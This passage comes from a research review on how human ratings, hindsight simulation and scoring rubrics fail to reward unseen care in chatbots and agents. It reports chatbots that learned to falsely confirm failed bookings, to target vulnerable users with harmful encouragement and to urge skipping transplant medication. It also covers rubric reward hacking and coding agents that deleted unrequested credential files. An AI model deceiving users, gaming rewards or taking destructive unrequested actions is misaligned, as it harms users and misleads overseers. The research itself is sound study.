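Readers found the same words more empathetic when they believed a doctor had written them. But the wording mattered more than the label, and the chatbot's replies scored higher under either label. Assistants who didn't know who had written each reply found more reassurance, validation of feelings and signs of listening in the chatbot's. The biggest difference was in how rushed the writer seemed (2.42 on a three-point scale for the doctors, against 1.11 for the chatbot).

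A long reply from a doctor is some evidence of care, because she could have spent the time on something else. A chatbot can write one just as long in seconds. Length may explain part of the chatbots' advantage in empathy ratings. In one small study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full replies scored significantly higher for empathy than health professionals' replies, but its brief replies did not.

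One of the exchanges Ruben and colleagues reproduce shows that a reply can express care without attending to the cause of someone's fear. A 28-year-old who might have a narrowed aorta was terrified after reading that people not treated as infants live to 35 on average. The doctor explained that the figure applied to people who never get treatment. The chatbot said the fear was understandable, described the condition and suggested seeing a mental health professional, but never mentioned the figure. This is a single example, and the assistants generally found more personalised listening in the chatbot's replies.

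The ratings could not measure what happened to the patients. In all 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, the raters had neither asked nor answered the questions, and only one study used a validated empathy scale. Ruben and colleagues left out replies that asked for more information, because these implied a longer conversation. They did not check whether the advice was correct, and they point out that doctors who volunteer on an anonymous forum may write differently when they reply to their own patients.

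There is still a good case for rewarding kind words. Howcroft and colleagues cite evidence that empathetic healthcare reduces patients' pain and anxiety and makes them more satisfied. Ruben and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who received AI replies felt more heard than those who received human replies, as long as they didn't know who had written them. The people giving the ratings were the ones receiving the support, and feeling heard is a benefit in itself. A reassuring sentence, which is fully visible in the transcript, can be part of good care for a frightened person, but it isn't evidence that the writer also noticed what was wrong.

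Raters who agree that kindness deserves a reward may still misjudge what a particular person needs. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese-language companion chatbot that had to suit users with very different tastes. Its developers argue that raters would favour the replies they would like to receive themselves, though one user may find a warm reply intrusive and another may find it natural. They used a language model to infer each user's preferences from the conversation, and had the people who originally labelled the conversations check the results. When they used existing language models to judge whether replies sounded human, the rewards kept rising while the chatbot's replies became strange, and they then trained their own judge.

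### Raters' working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters working under prolonged strain come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and delay suggesting practical help. If many raters work under similar conditions, their preferences may shift in the same direction, and quality checks based on agreement between raters would miss the change.

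The paper's evidence that raters are under strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have faced disturbing material, high workloads and little support. Much less public evidence exists about people who compare chatbot replies. The paper's figures for how much strain might change ratings are illustrative, and nobody has measured the effect.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a pilot study but report no results. Researchers would collect five replies to each of 200 prompts from each of three versions of an open model, Tülu 3 8B, saved after successive stages of training. They would measure features such as how early a reply offers validation and how much practical help follows. The pilot would test whether these measures are reliable and whether the pattern is stronger for distressing prompts than for neutral ones. It could not show that raters' strain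 caused the pattern, since the training data and methods also change between stages. Showing that would require records of individual raters over time or an experiment that varies their working conditions.

### Evidence about unseen work

Among the kinds of care that may leave no readable trace, fact-checking is the one these studies address most directly. A rater with enough time and knowledge could find a factual error in the text. But Hosking and colleagues showed that paid raters often missed such errors, especially in assertive texts, so effort spent avoiding them can earn less credit than it deserves. Fein and colleagues' results also bear directly on honesty about what a check found. A model that checks an answer, remains unsure and says so will often score lower than one that hides its doubt.

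The evidence about attentiveness and restraint is less direct. None of these experiments planted an unmentioned need for a chatbot to notice, as Weiner's team did with its actors. OpenAI's rubrics cover restraint in what a reply contains, not restraint in actions such as leaving a file alone. No one compared two replies that were identical except that the model had checked one of them. The rating studies suggest that when raters can't see whether a model has checked its work, they judge partly by how sure it sounds. Training can then teach a model to sound sure, which is usually easier than checking.

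## Rating a reply after its consequences are known

The word "football" means different sports in Britain and the United States. A chatbot that gets a question about football can guess which sport the user means, or it can ask. A rater who compares these two replies before the conversation continues sees only a complete answer and a clarifying question. The benefit of asking appears in the next turn, when the user says which sport they meant and the chatbot gives the right answer.

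In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that language models guess so often because of this way of comparing replies. They and other researchers have tried rating replies later, after the next few turns of the conversation or after the user has acted on the advice.

### Ranking a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues used questions people had typed into Google, each with answers from several annotators. The annotators often disagreed because they read the question differently. The researchers treated each distinct answer as the one a different user wanted.

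For each question, a model produced six clarifying questions and one direct answer. A second model played each user in turn and replied to each clarifying question, knowing which answer that user wanted. The system then used that reply to answer the original question. A clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted, and the direct answer's score was the share of users it satisfied immediately.

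Suppose two users ask about football and mean different sports. A direct answer satisfies one of them and scores 0.5, while a good clarifying question leads both to the right answer and scores 1. If both users mean the same sport, a correct direct answer also scores 1. It then ties with the clarifying question but is ranked higher, which discourages needless questions. The researchers then trained the model to make the higher-ranked reply in each pair more likely.

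They tested the method on 1,960 questions with three language models. The table gives the F1 score out of 100, which rises when a system finds more of the correct answers and gives fewer wrong ones.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, with no training on rankings | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with rankings from a standard reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
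| Always asks, with rankings from the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The standard reward model was trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, but its rankings helped little and slightly lowered the score for Llama 3. Ranking questions by the final answers worked better with all three models. Part of that advantage may come from training on the same kind of answers the test uses.

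Asking a clarifying question also helped when the user's question had only one meaning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such questions can help a model find the right answer even when nothing is ambiguous. Another possible explanation is that the simulated user knew the answer and gave a hint, although the researchers discarded replies that contained the answer itself.

Teaching a model when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer chose to answer 44% of the time and scored 24.3, far below the version that always asked. Its choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was better at recognising questions it could answer correctly without help.

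### Looking further ahead

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to longer conversations. After each reply, a language model playing the user continues the conversation several times, for a few turns each. The reply's reward is the average score of these continuations. The score combines success at the task, a penalty for length and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

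In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The first reply supplies a program, but the program also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. The second reply asks about the details first. A language model that judged immediate helpfulness rated the first reply higher because it looked more complete. A measure of immediate task success gave both replies zero, since the first program was wrong and the second reply contained no program. Only the rewards based on later turns strongly favoured the second reply.

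Training on these rewards raised the share of difficult mathematics problems solved from 11.0% to 16.5%. Instructing the original model to ask questions raised it to 12.5%. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model.

The training also led the model to ask more needless questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. One participant complained that the assistant had asked for information they had already given it. Rewarding a model for asking at the right time can therefore lead it to ask too often, even when the reward includes a penalty for length.

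### Showing the rater what happened next

A longer conversation may still end before the user finds out whether the advice was good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a chatbot that advises shoppers. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. If the chatbot falsely says that one does, the shopper leaves happy and gives the chatbot a high rating.

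A shopper who rates the chatbot at that point has to estimate how useful the advice will turn out to be, and the chatbot's own words are the main evidence. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating either by giving better advice or by making the shopper more optimistic about it. In the model by Lang and colleagues, the rater did not see everything the agent had done, whereas the shopper can read the whole conversation and still misjudge how useful the advice will be.

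In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the shopper first talks to the chatbot and then chooses a product or buys nothing. A language model then simulates the result, such as the television turning out not to have 8K resolution. The rater sees this result before judging the conversation, and training uses that judgement. The developers can leave the conversation out of that model's instructions, so that the chatbot's claims about a product cannot affect the simulated result of buying it.

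The theory concerns how far ahead the rater needs to see. Let N be the number of steps she sees after the conversation, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of each step relative to the one before. If one step's reward can vary by at most D, comparing two policies over N steps gives the true difference in value to within:

γ^(N+1) × D ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, the possible error is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. As N grows, a rater like the one in Lang and colleagues' model makes choices closer to those she would make if she saw everything that followed. But the result assumes that what she sees is accurate. The error shrinks because the theory gives less weight to later events, so even a serious harm adds little to it if the harm comes far in the future.

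In the experiments, a language model played both the shopper and the rater. The researchers measured the advice's true value separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,200 when the cheapest suitable option cost $900 scored 0.75.

Training Llama 2 on immediate ratings raised its average rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average true value fell to −0.71, so the shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. With ratings given in hindsight, the average true value was 0.18, which is better than buying nothing but well short of the maximum of 1.

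Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, both versions of Llama 3. The participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
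| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot. But the setting was artificial. The researchers told participants what they needed, the chatbots' replies had been written in advance, and the success of each purchase could depend on a feature that was easy to check.

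Other experiments confirm that a chatbot can win immediate approval without serving the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the booking system failed but users saw only the chatbot's messages, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement, and the chatbot learned to offer it to them while treating everyone else normally. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. Feedback given after users had acted on advice could also mislead. In one setting, users who had made a harmful choice described a pleasant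 experience and gave higher ratings, so the chatbot learned to encourage such choices, including skipping a dose of medicine after an organ transplant.

### How good the simulator has to be

The simulated transplant patient felt fine because the simulation stopped before any harm could appear. A simulator can also be wrong about what happens within the period it covers, and training then rewards replies that score well because of the simulator's mistakes.

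Liang and colleagues reply that such mistakes need not encourage deception. If the simulator works out the result of a purchase without seeing the chatbot's sales pitch, the chatbot cannot improve that result by exaggerating. They tested a much weaker simulator, the same small model they were training as the chatbot. The average true value was 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 from the larger simulator but far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

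This is a good answer to the worry about exaggeration, but the chatbot still influences which product the shopper buys. If the simulator consistently overrates one brand, a chatbot can score higher by recommending it. The shop was also an easy case, since checking whether a purchase was suitable meant looking up a feature on a list.

The defence does not cover simulated conversations, because the simulated user has to read the chatbot's reply to answer it. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulator matters in such conversations in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant on whole conversations, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to act like a user, and the other was trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

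Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score against that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks, they preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the model of real users to the untrained version 58.1% of the time. Using a larger simulator brought a significant improvement only when it modelled real users.

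Participants in that study chose between replies at every turn, before they had a finished document. The results therefore show that people preferred the second assistant during the conversation, but they don't show that it led to better writing.

A likely reason for the difference is that role-playing models are too helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators played customers asking the same agent for help with flights and shop orders. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and the simulators tended to give all the details at the start. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-5.1 also gave the agent a higher overall score than people did, by 18% of the scale.

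These differences matter for training an agent to be attentive. An agent that is always told the whole problem at once doesn't need to ask questions or notice hints, as the doctors in Weiner's studies had to when a patient mentioned losing his job.

Making simulated users less forthcoming may not be enough. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), agents saw only part of the simulated user's reply during training. They served uncommunicative users no better than agents trained with fully communicative users.

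Simulators can be improved, however. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes training a simulator to write replies that a judge cannot tell from a real user's. Evaluations by both people and language models found its replies more human-like than those produced by two other training methods, though the simulator might learn to exploit weaknesses in the judge. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses a simulator that also generates the user's thoughts and reactions, and turns these into coaching notes on individual replies, which give the assistant more guidance than a single score for the whole conversation.

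Simulators trained on real users' messages can still be unrealistic in some tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that one of these, UserLM-8B, was less realistic overall than most general-purpose models. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. They attribute its poor results to difficulty following complex role-playing instructions. Such a simulator may therefore suit open conversation, as in the study by Suh and colleagues, better than tasks that give the customer a detailed brief.

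### Waiting for real users

A developer can avoid simulation by waiting to see what users do, and the quickest evidence is their next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no, gets something else and complains. The method shows the model this complaint and recalculates how probable each word of its original reply would have been. Training then discourages the words that the complaint made less probable. This uses feedback that people already give, but users can't complain about mistakes they haven't noticed.

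Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, waited longer. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate chatbot conversations about things like homework, shopping and travel, and asked again when they opened an email that seemed related to the conversation. Over two weeks, they rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

In 40 of these conversations, participants changed their rating of how much they trusted the chatbot, lowering it in 32. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy no longer applied. But another raised their rating after reading several research papers, so waiting can also reveal that an answer was better than it first seemed.

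Eight people are too few to show how often this happens. Of the five qualities analysed, only trust showed a statistically significant overall change, and only narrowly (p = 0.045). The researchers did not train a chatbot on the second ratings, so whether a two-day delay would produce better advice remains untested. Longer delays would catch more consequences but would also slow training and allow more unrelated events to affect the result.

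### Precautions against problems that never arise

Later ratings can reward some care that leaves no trace in the original transcript. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an agent gained nothing by checking for a problem that the evaluator could not see. If the customer instead rates the work a month later, after discovering that data is missing, the problem lowers the score, so checking for it can increase the agent's net reward.

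Knowing the outcome doesn't help a rater see the value of a precaution when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a chatbot advises a user to back up her files before updating her computer, and the update goes smoothly. A rater who sees only that she spent half an hour making a copy she never needed may prefer a reply without the advice.

The studies with real people also gave raters little evidence of problems that a reply had prevented. In the shopping experiment, participants who bought nothing received no further information before giving their second rating. If the chatbot had talked them out of an unsuitable television, they did not learn that it would have disappointed them. The browser extension asked for a second rating only when a related email arrived, and a problem that never occurs rarely produces an email.

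Simulating several futures can help. Zhang and colleagues' method credits a clarifying question because it includes several users who typed the same words but meant different things. If it included only a user who meant the most common thing, a direct answer would often do just as well, and the tie would go to the direct answer. Similarly, a simulator could run the computer update many times, with the update failing in some runs.

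Rare problems take many simulated runs to detect. If 1 update in 50 destroys files, three simulated updates have a 94% chance of all succeeding, and 50 have a 36% chance. The developer could make failures more common in the simulation and then reduce their weight in the average to match their real frequency. That would give the warning roughly the credit it deserves, but only for dangers the simulator can produce. If the simulator never makes an update fail, the warning will look like a waste of time in every run.

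## Scoring lists that reward what an answer contains

A rubric is a list of things a good answer should contain. A developer who knows that people should back up their files before an update can add "advises the user to make a backup" to the rubric. A chatbot's reply then earns credit for that advice whether or not the update fails, so the developer doesn't have to simulate failed updates. Rubrics also make reinforcement learning possible on questions without a single right answer, such as medical ones. But several studies in 2026 found that training on rubrics can make answers longer and less accurate while their scores rise.

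### From a list to a reward

Each question has its own rubric. Every item on it, or criterion, describes something an answer might do and has a weight, which is positive if the developer wants it and negative if not. A language model acts as the grader and decides yes or no for each criterion. In Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is:

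R = (P + N) ÷ T

P is the total weight of the positive criteria that the answer meets. N is the total absolute weight of the negative criteria that it avoids. T is the total absolute weight of all the criteria, so R lies between 0 and 1.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric has one criterion, worth +9, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. If the developer adds another, worth −3, for "includes facts that don't help with the test", an answer earns 3 points by leaving such facts out. An answer that gives only the limewater test then scores (9 + 3) ÷ 12 = 1. One that also explains when the white solid dissolves scores 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75, and "I don't know" scores 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25. Without the negative criterion, both limewater answers score 1, so the shorter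 one gets no credit for leaving out the extra explanation.

A criterion with a negative weight has to describe the unwanted behaviour. If the developer writes "does not include irrelevant facts" and gives it a weight of −3, the grader marks it as met for a good answer, which then loses points. The instructions for writing criteria in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) warn against this mistake.

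### Graders that misapply the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions and separately on 19,806 science questions. In each field they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as a reference panel. The weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong grader agreed on 92% in both fields.

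Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share, by weight, of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the grader gave full credit to an answer that met only part of the criterion. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related statement in place of the specific one required. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

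*AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether language models notice deleted text, and it suggests why they give credit for missing content. A model processes a document by attending to its words, and a missing sentence has no words to attend to. The models tested are now old, but the graders of clinical notes described earlier had similar trouble with omissions.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a simple way to limit the damage from a weak grader. They leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on one trick that always satisfies the same criterion. Late in training, a stronger judge gave an 8-billion-parameter model 57.4 on science questions when about half of the criteria were dropped, compared with 50.4 when all were kept. On medical questions, the scores were 30.1 and 28.2. The science score still fell 16 points from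 its peak with dropped criteria, compared with 22 points without. Dropping criteria also can't help with a fault that the rubric never mentioned.

### Higher scores and worse answers

To study faults in the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong grader with the same model before rubric training. The three frontier models judged pairs of answers to 500 questions, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier version on 78.4% when they didn't.

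The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Overall ratings also fell in the other three runs, though less with the strong grader than with the weak one. The trained model did best in the science run with the strong grader, but still won only 37.6% of comparisons.

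### Presence and absence

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the criteria require. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 questions. Presence criteria require the answer to contain something, such as a fact, three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Absence criteria require it to be free of errors or specific unwanted content, as in "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria." All the weights in these rubrics were positive, so an answer earned points for meeting an absence criterion.

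| Criteria | Share of total weight | Met by untrained model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All presence criteria | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Safety disclaimers only | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All absence criteria | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Verified correctness only | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoiding unwanted content only | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The rise of 14.9 points in presence criteria added about 13 points to the model's average score out of 100, and the fall of 2.0 points in absence criteria lowered it by about 0.2. Even if the model had stopped meeting absence criteria altogether, it would have lost only 4.4 points. A presence criterion can measure very little. For example, the trained model included the required warnings far more often, yet the judges rated its answers slightly less safe.

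A rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way the answer might mislead, ramble or sound too certain. This makes restraint especially hard to reward. If a patient needs only one blood test, a rubric can name it. But to reward a doctor for ordering nothing else, the rubric would have to list every scan, drug and referral the patient doesn't need, or include a general rule against unnecessary care that the grader can apply reliably.

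*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured what a typical medical rubric rewards. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, while naming an item from the rubric without analysing it added 7.3 points. Adding a needless high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Such a reward would do little to discourage mistakes like ordering cancer tests for the man who needed meals.

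Even if a scoring list had a criterion for omitting each needless test, a model that considered a test and rejected it would get no more credit than one that never thought of it. In group-based training, such a criterion would have an effect only when some attempts recommend the test.

### How strong the evidence is

Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence about the cause is correlational. As training progressed, answers that met more presence criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more incorrect claims (0.20). These answers contained more claims of every kind, and the proportion that were wrong did not rise with the number of presence criteria met. The researchers also trained only one model in each setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

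All the judges were language models. The panel's verdicts on individual criteria matched human experts' verdicts fairly well, but that check did not cover its overall preferences. The judges without a rubric also had instructions that named the five qualities in the table above and told them to pay special attention to false claims.

Such instructions can greatly change the result. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained a model on a modified rubric reward and compared it with the untrained model. A judge preferred the trained model in 20.7% of comparisons when given the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, and in 88.6% when given different instructions. Ryu, Kim and colleagues did not repeat this test for a model trained on an ordinary rubric, so a judge that gives less weight to brevity and accuracy might also prefer that model to the untrained one.

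Medicine may also be an unusually bad case. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. They disagreed about the science answers, and both preferred the rubric-trained model for creative and other writing.

### HealthBench's penalties

HealthBench is a test of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by doctors. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Some criteria carry negative points, and an answer's score is the sum of the points for all the criteria that apply, divided by the total of the positive points. Scored this way, the three answers about carbon dioxide would get 1, 0.67 and 0, so "I don't know" would no longer earn anything for avoiding padding.

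Mahmoud and colleagues classified HealthBench's criteria in the same way and found a better balance, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. They also tested their medical model on HealthBench's questions. Training raised the share of presence criteria the model met by 8.7 points and lowered the share of absence criteria it met by 0.3 points. Its overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24. But the model was trained on the other, less balanced rubrics, so this result does not show what training on HealthBench's weights would do.

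HealthBench also favours long answers, as many human raters do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria. OpenAI now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points to shorter answers. GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, fell from 64.2 to 50.9 and from first to last among the five models listed. The adjustment makes scores harder to inflate, but it penalises a necessary warning as much as padding of the same length.

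### Adding criteria during training

A developer can wait to see what a model does wrong and then add criteria against it. Rezaei and colleagues automated this. At each training step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers to a question, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. It turns the differences into about eight new criteria, such as "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration."

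On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, a model trained on fixed human-written rubrics won 46.4% of comparisons, while two versions trained with added criteria won 54.0% and 55.0%. The gain was smaller after a correction for length, with win rates of 28.0% for the first model and 31.5% and 30.4% for the other two.

Ryu and colleagues later applied the method to medical questions, along with two simpler remedies. One adds two criteria, that every part of the answer should be necessary and that every claim should be correct. The other gives absence criteria more weight. The table shows the results with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Coverage is the weighted share of the rubric that the answers met.

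| Training reward | Coverage | Preferred to untrained model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on absence | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Criteria added during training | 38.7% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference, no rubric score | 27.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
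| Rubric plus a check of every sentence | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two studies are consistent. Rezaei and colleagues showed that adding criteria can improve on a fixed rubric, and Ryu and colleagues also found a small improvement. But in medicine that improvement was far too small to make the trained model's answers better than the untrained model's. The model trained with added criteria met 36.9% of the absence criteria, no better than the model trained with the ordinary rubric (37.2%) and worse than the untrained model (40.4%).

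The general criteria may have failed because the grader gives one verdict on the whole answer. If an answer contains ten needless sentences and the model removes one, the answer still fails "every part is needed", so the model gets no reward for the improvement.

Automatically written criteria can also be wrong. Rezaei and colleagues give "This reaction is specific to CO2" as an example of a useful sentence that the limewater rubric fails to reward. Sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a new criterion for that sentence would reward an error. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* reports that its system sometimes produced conflicting criteria. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a more limited revision, in which a language model rewrites an existing penalty to catch subtler forms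 of the same fault but may not change its purpose or weight.

### Changing how the points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up rubric points, which lets a model miss the most important decision and make up the points with easy items. After ordinary rubric training, a small model's coverage of HealthBench's rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria agreed by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a parent wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

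The researchers then sorted the same criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This raised the physicians' score to 34.9. Cutting the answers' length by 42% instead raised it only to 27.1, and changing the weights did not help. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that adding up points for separate criteria contributes to the problem. Much of the rest could still be due to the rubrics omitting important faults, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest.

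The full method also gives each group a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. With these clauses, adding a needless high-risk test lowered the reward by 5.8 points. After training, the physicians' score was 36.8 with the clauses and 34.5 without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, a confirmed fault similarly cancels the credit from the positive criteria. With rules like these, someone still has to think of each fault in advance.

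Ryu and colleagues' own method, FORK, avoids listing faults. A grader splits the answer into sentences and decides whether each one is factually correct and whether it helps to meet a criterion in the rubric. Several sentences that address the same criterion share the credit for it, so repetition earns little. Precision is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary, and recall is the ordinary rubric score. The basic version of the reward is:

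2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An answer with a recall of 0.6 scores 0.75 if every sentence is correct and necessary (a precision of 1), but only 0.4 if precision is 0.3. A needless sentence therefore lowers the reward even if nobody thought to forbid it. A model trained with a version of this reward that gives recall slightly more weight met 42.9% of absence criteria, more than the untrained model, and nearly as many presence criteria as a model trained with ordinary rubrics.

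FORK discourages unnecessary content, but it can also penalise attention to a user's circumstances. Suppose a man with asthma mentions losing his job, and the rubric's author overlooks the remark. An answer with four correct, necessary sentences and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.67. If the model adds a fifth sentence suggesting a cheaper inhaler, which meets no criterion, precision falls to 0.8 and the reward falls to 0.62. Under an ordinary rubric, the suggestion would not have affected the score, but FORK trains the model to leave it out.

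## Coding agents that do more than they were asked

An unrequested step by a coding agent can do much more damage than an unrequested sentence about a cheaper inhaler, which takes a few seconds to read at most. Coding agents run commands and edit files on a user's computer, and may delete something the user can't get back.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to tidy up a folder of five files. Two files were rubbish and two belonged to the project. The fifth, .env.old, held the only copy of the credentials (passwords and keys) for a live system. A restrained agent would delete the two rubbish files and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents also deleted the credentials, and in one run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, emptied the folder.

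The task-completion check tests only whether the rubbish is gone, so the run that emptied the folder passes, just like one that deleted only the rubbish. Training on that check alone would give an agent no reason to leave the credentials alone.

### What counts as overeager

Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the user's request does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads something sensitive. In symbols, an action a is overeager if:

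a ∉ A, and either W(a) ≠ ∅ or R(a) ∩ S ≠ ∅

A is the set of authorised actions, W(a) is what action a changes, and R(a) is what it reads. S is a list, fixed in advance, of sensitive places such as the file that stores a user's past commands. Reading ordinary project files therefore never counts as overeager, and neither does planning a deletion without carrying it out. The definition also doesn't cover an agent that skips a step it should have taken.

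### Traps and logs

Each of the benchmark's 500 scenarios has one set of checks for whether the agent finished the task and another set, called traps, for specific actions outside the request. A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one trap. An agent that does nothing triggers no traps but fails the task.

Like the hints in Weiner's medical cases, the traps are planted so that different behaviour produces different records. To confirm this, the researchers compared scripts for a cautious, a moderate and an aggressive agent. Each script had to trigger every trap that the more cautious scripts triggered, and the aggressive script had to trigger at least one that the cautious script avoided. In one clean-up scenario, the cautious script deletes only temporary files and triggers no traps. The moderate script also deletes an old database file, which triggers one trap. The aggressive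 script deletes two whole folders and triggers two traps.

This requirement did little filtering in practice. The researchers rejected only 5 of 505 candidate scenarios, all because they duplicated others.

The third requirement is a log of every channel through which the agent could overreach. A recorder that intercepts typed commands catches a deletion but misses changes made with the agent's built-in editing tools, which bypass the command line. Qu and colleagues therefore also recorded each agent's own stream of events and compared the files before and after each run. They then used fixed rules, rather than a language model, to decide whether the agent had triggered a trap.

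The traps can't show whether an agent chose to leave the credentials alone or never noticed them.

### Results for four products

A coding agent combines a language model with a product, the software that gives the model its tools and decides which actions need the user's approval. Qu and colleagues carried out about 7,500 runs with four products and six models. The table shows the share of overeager runs for the three models they tested with all four products.

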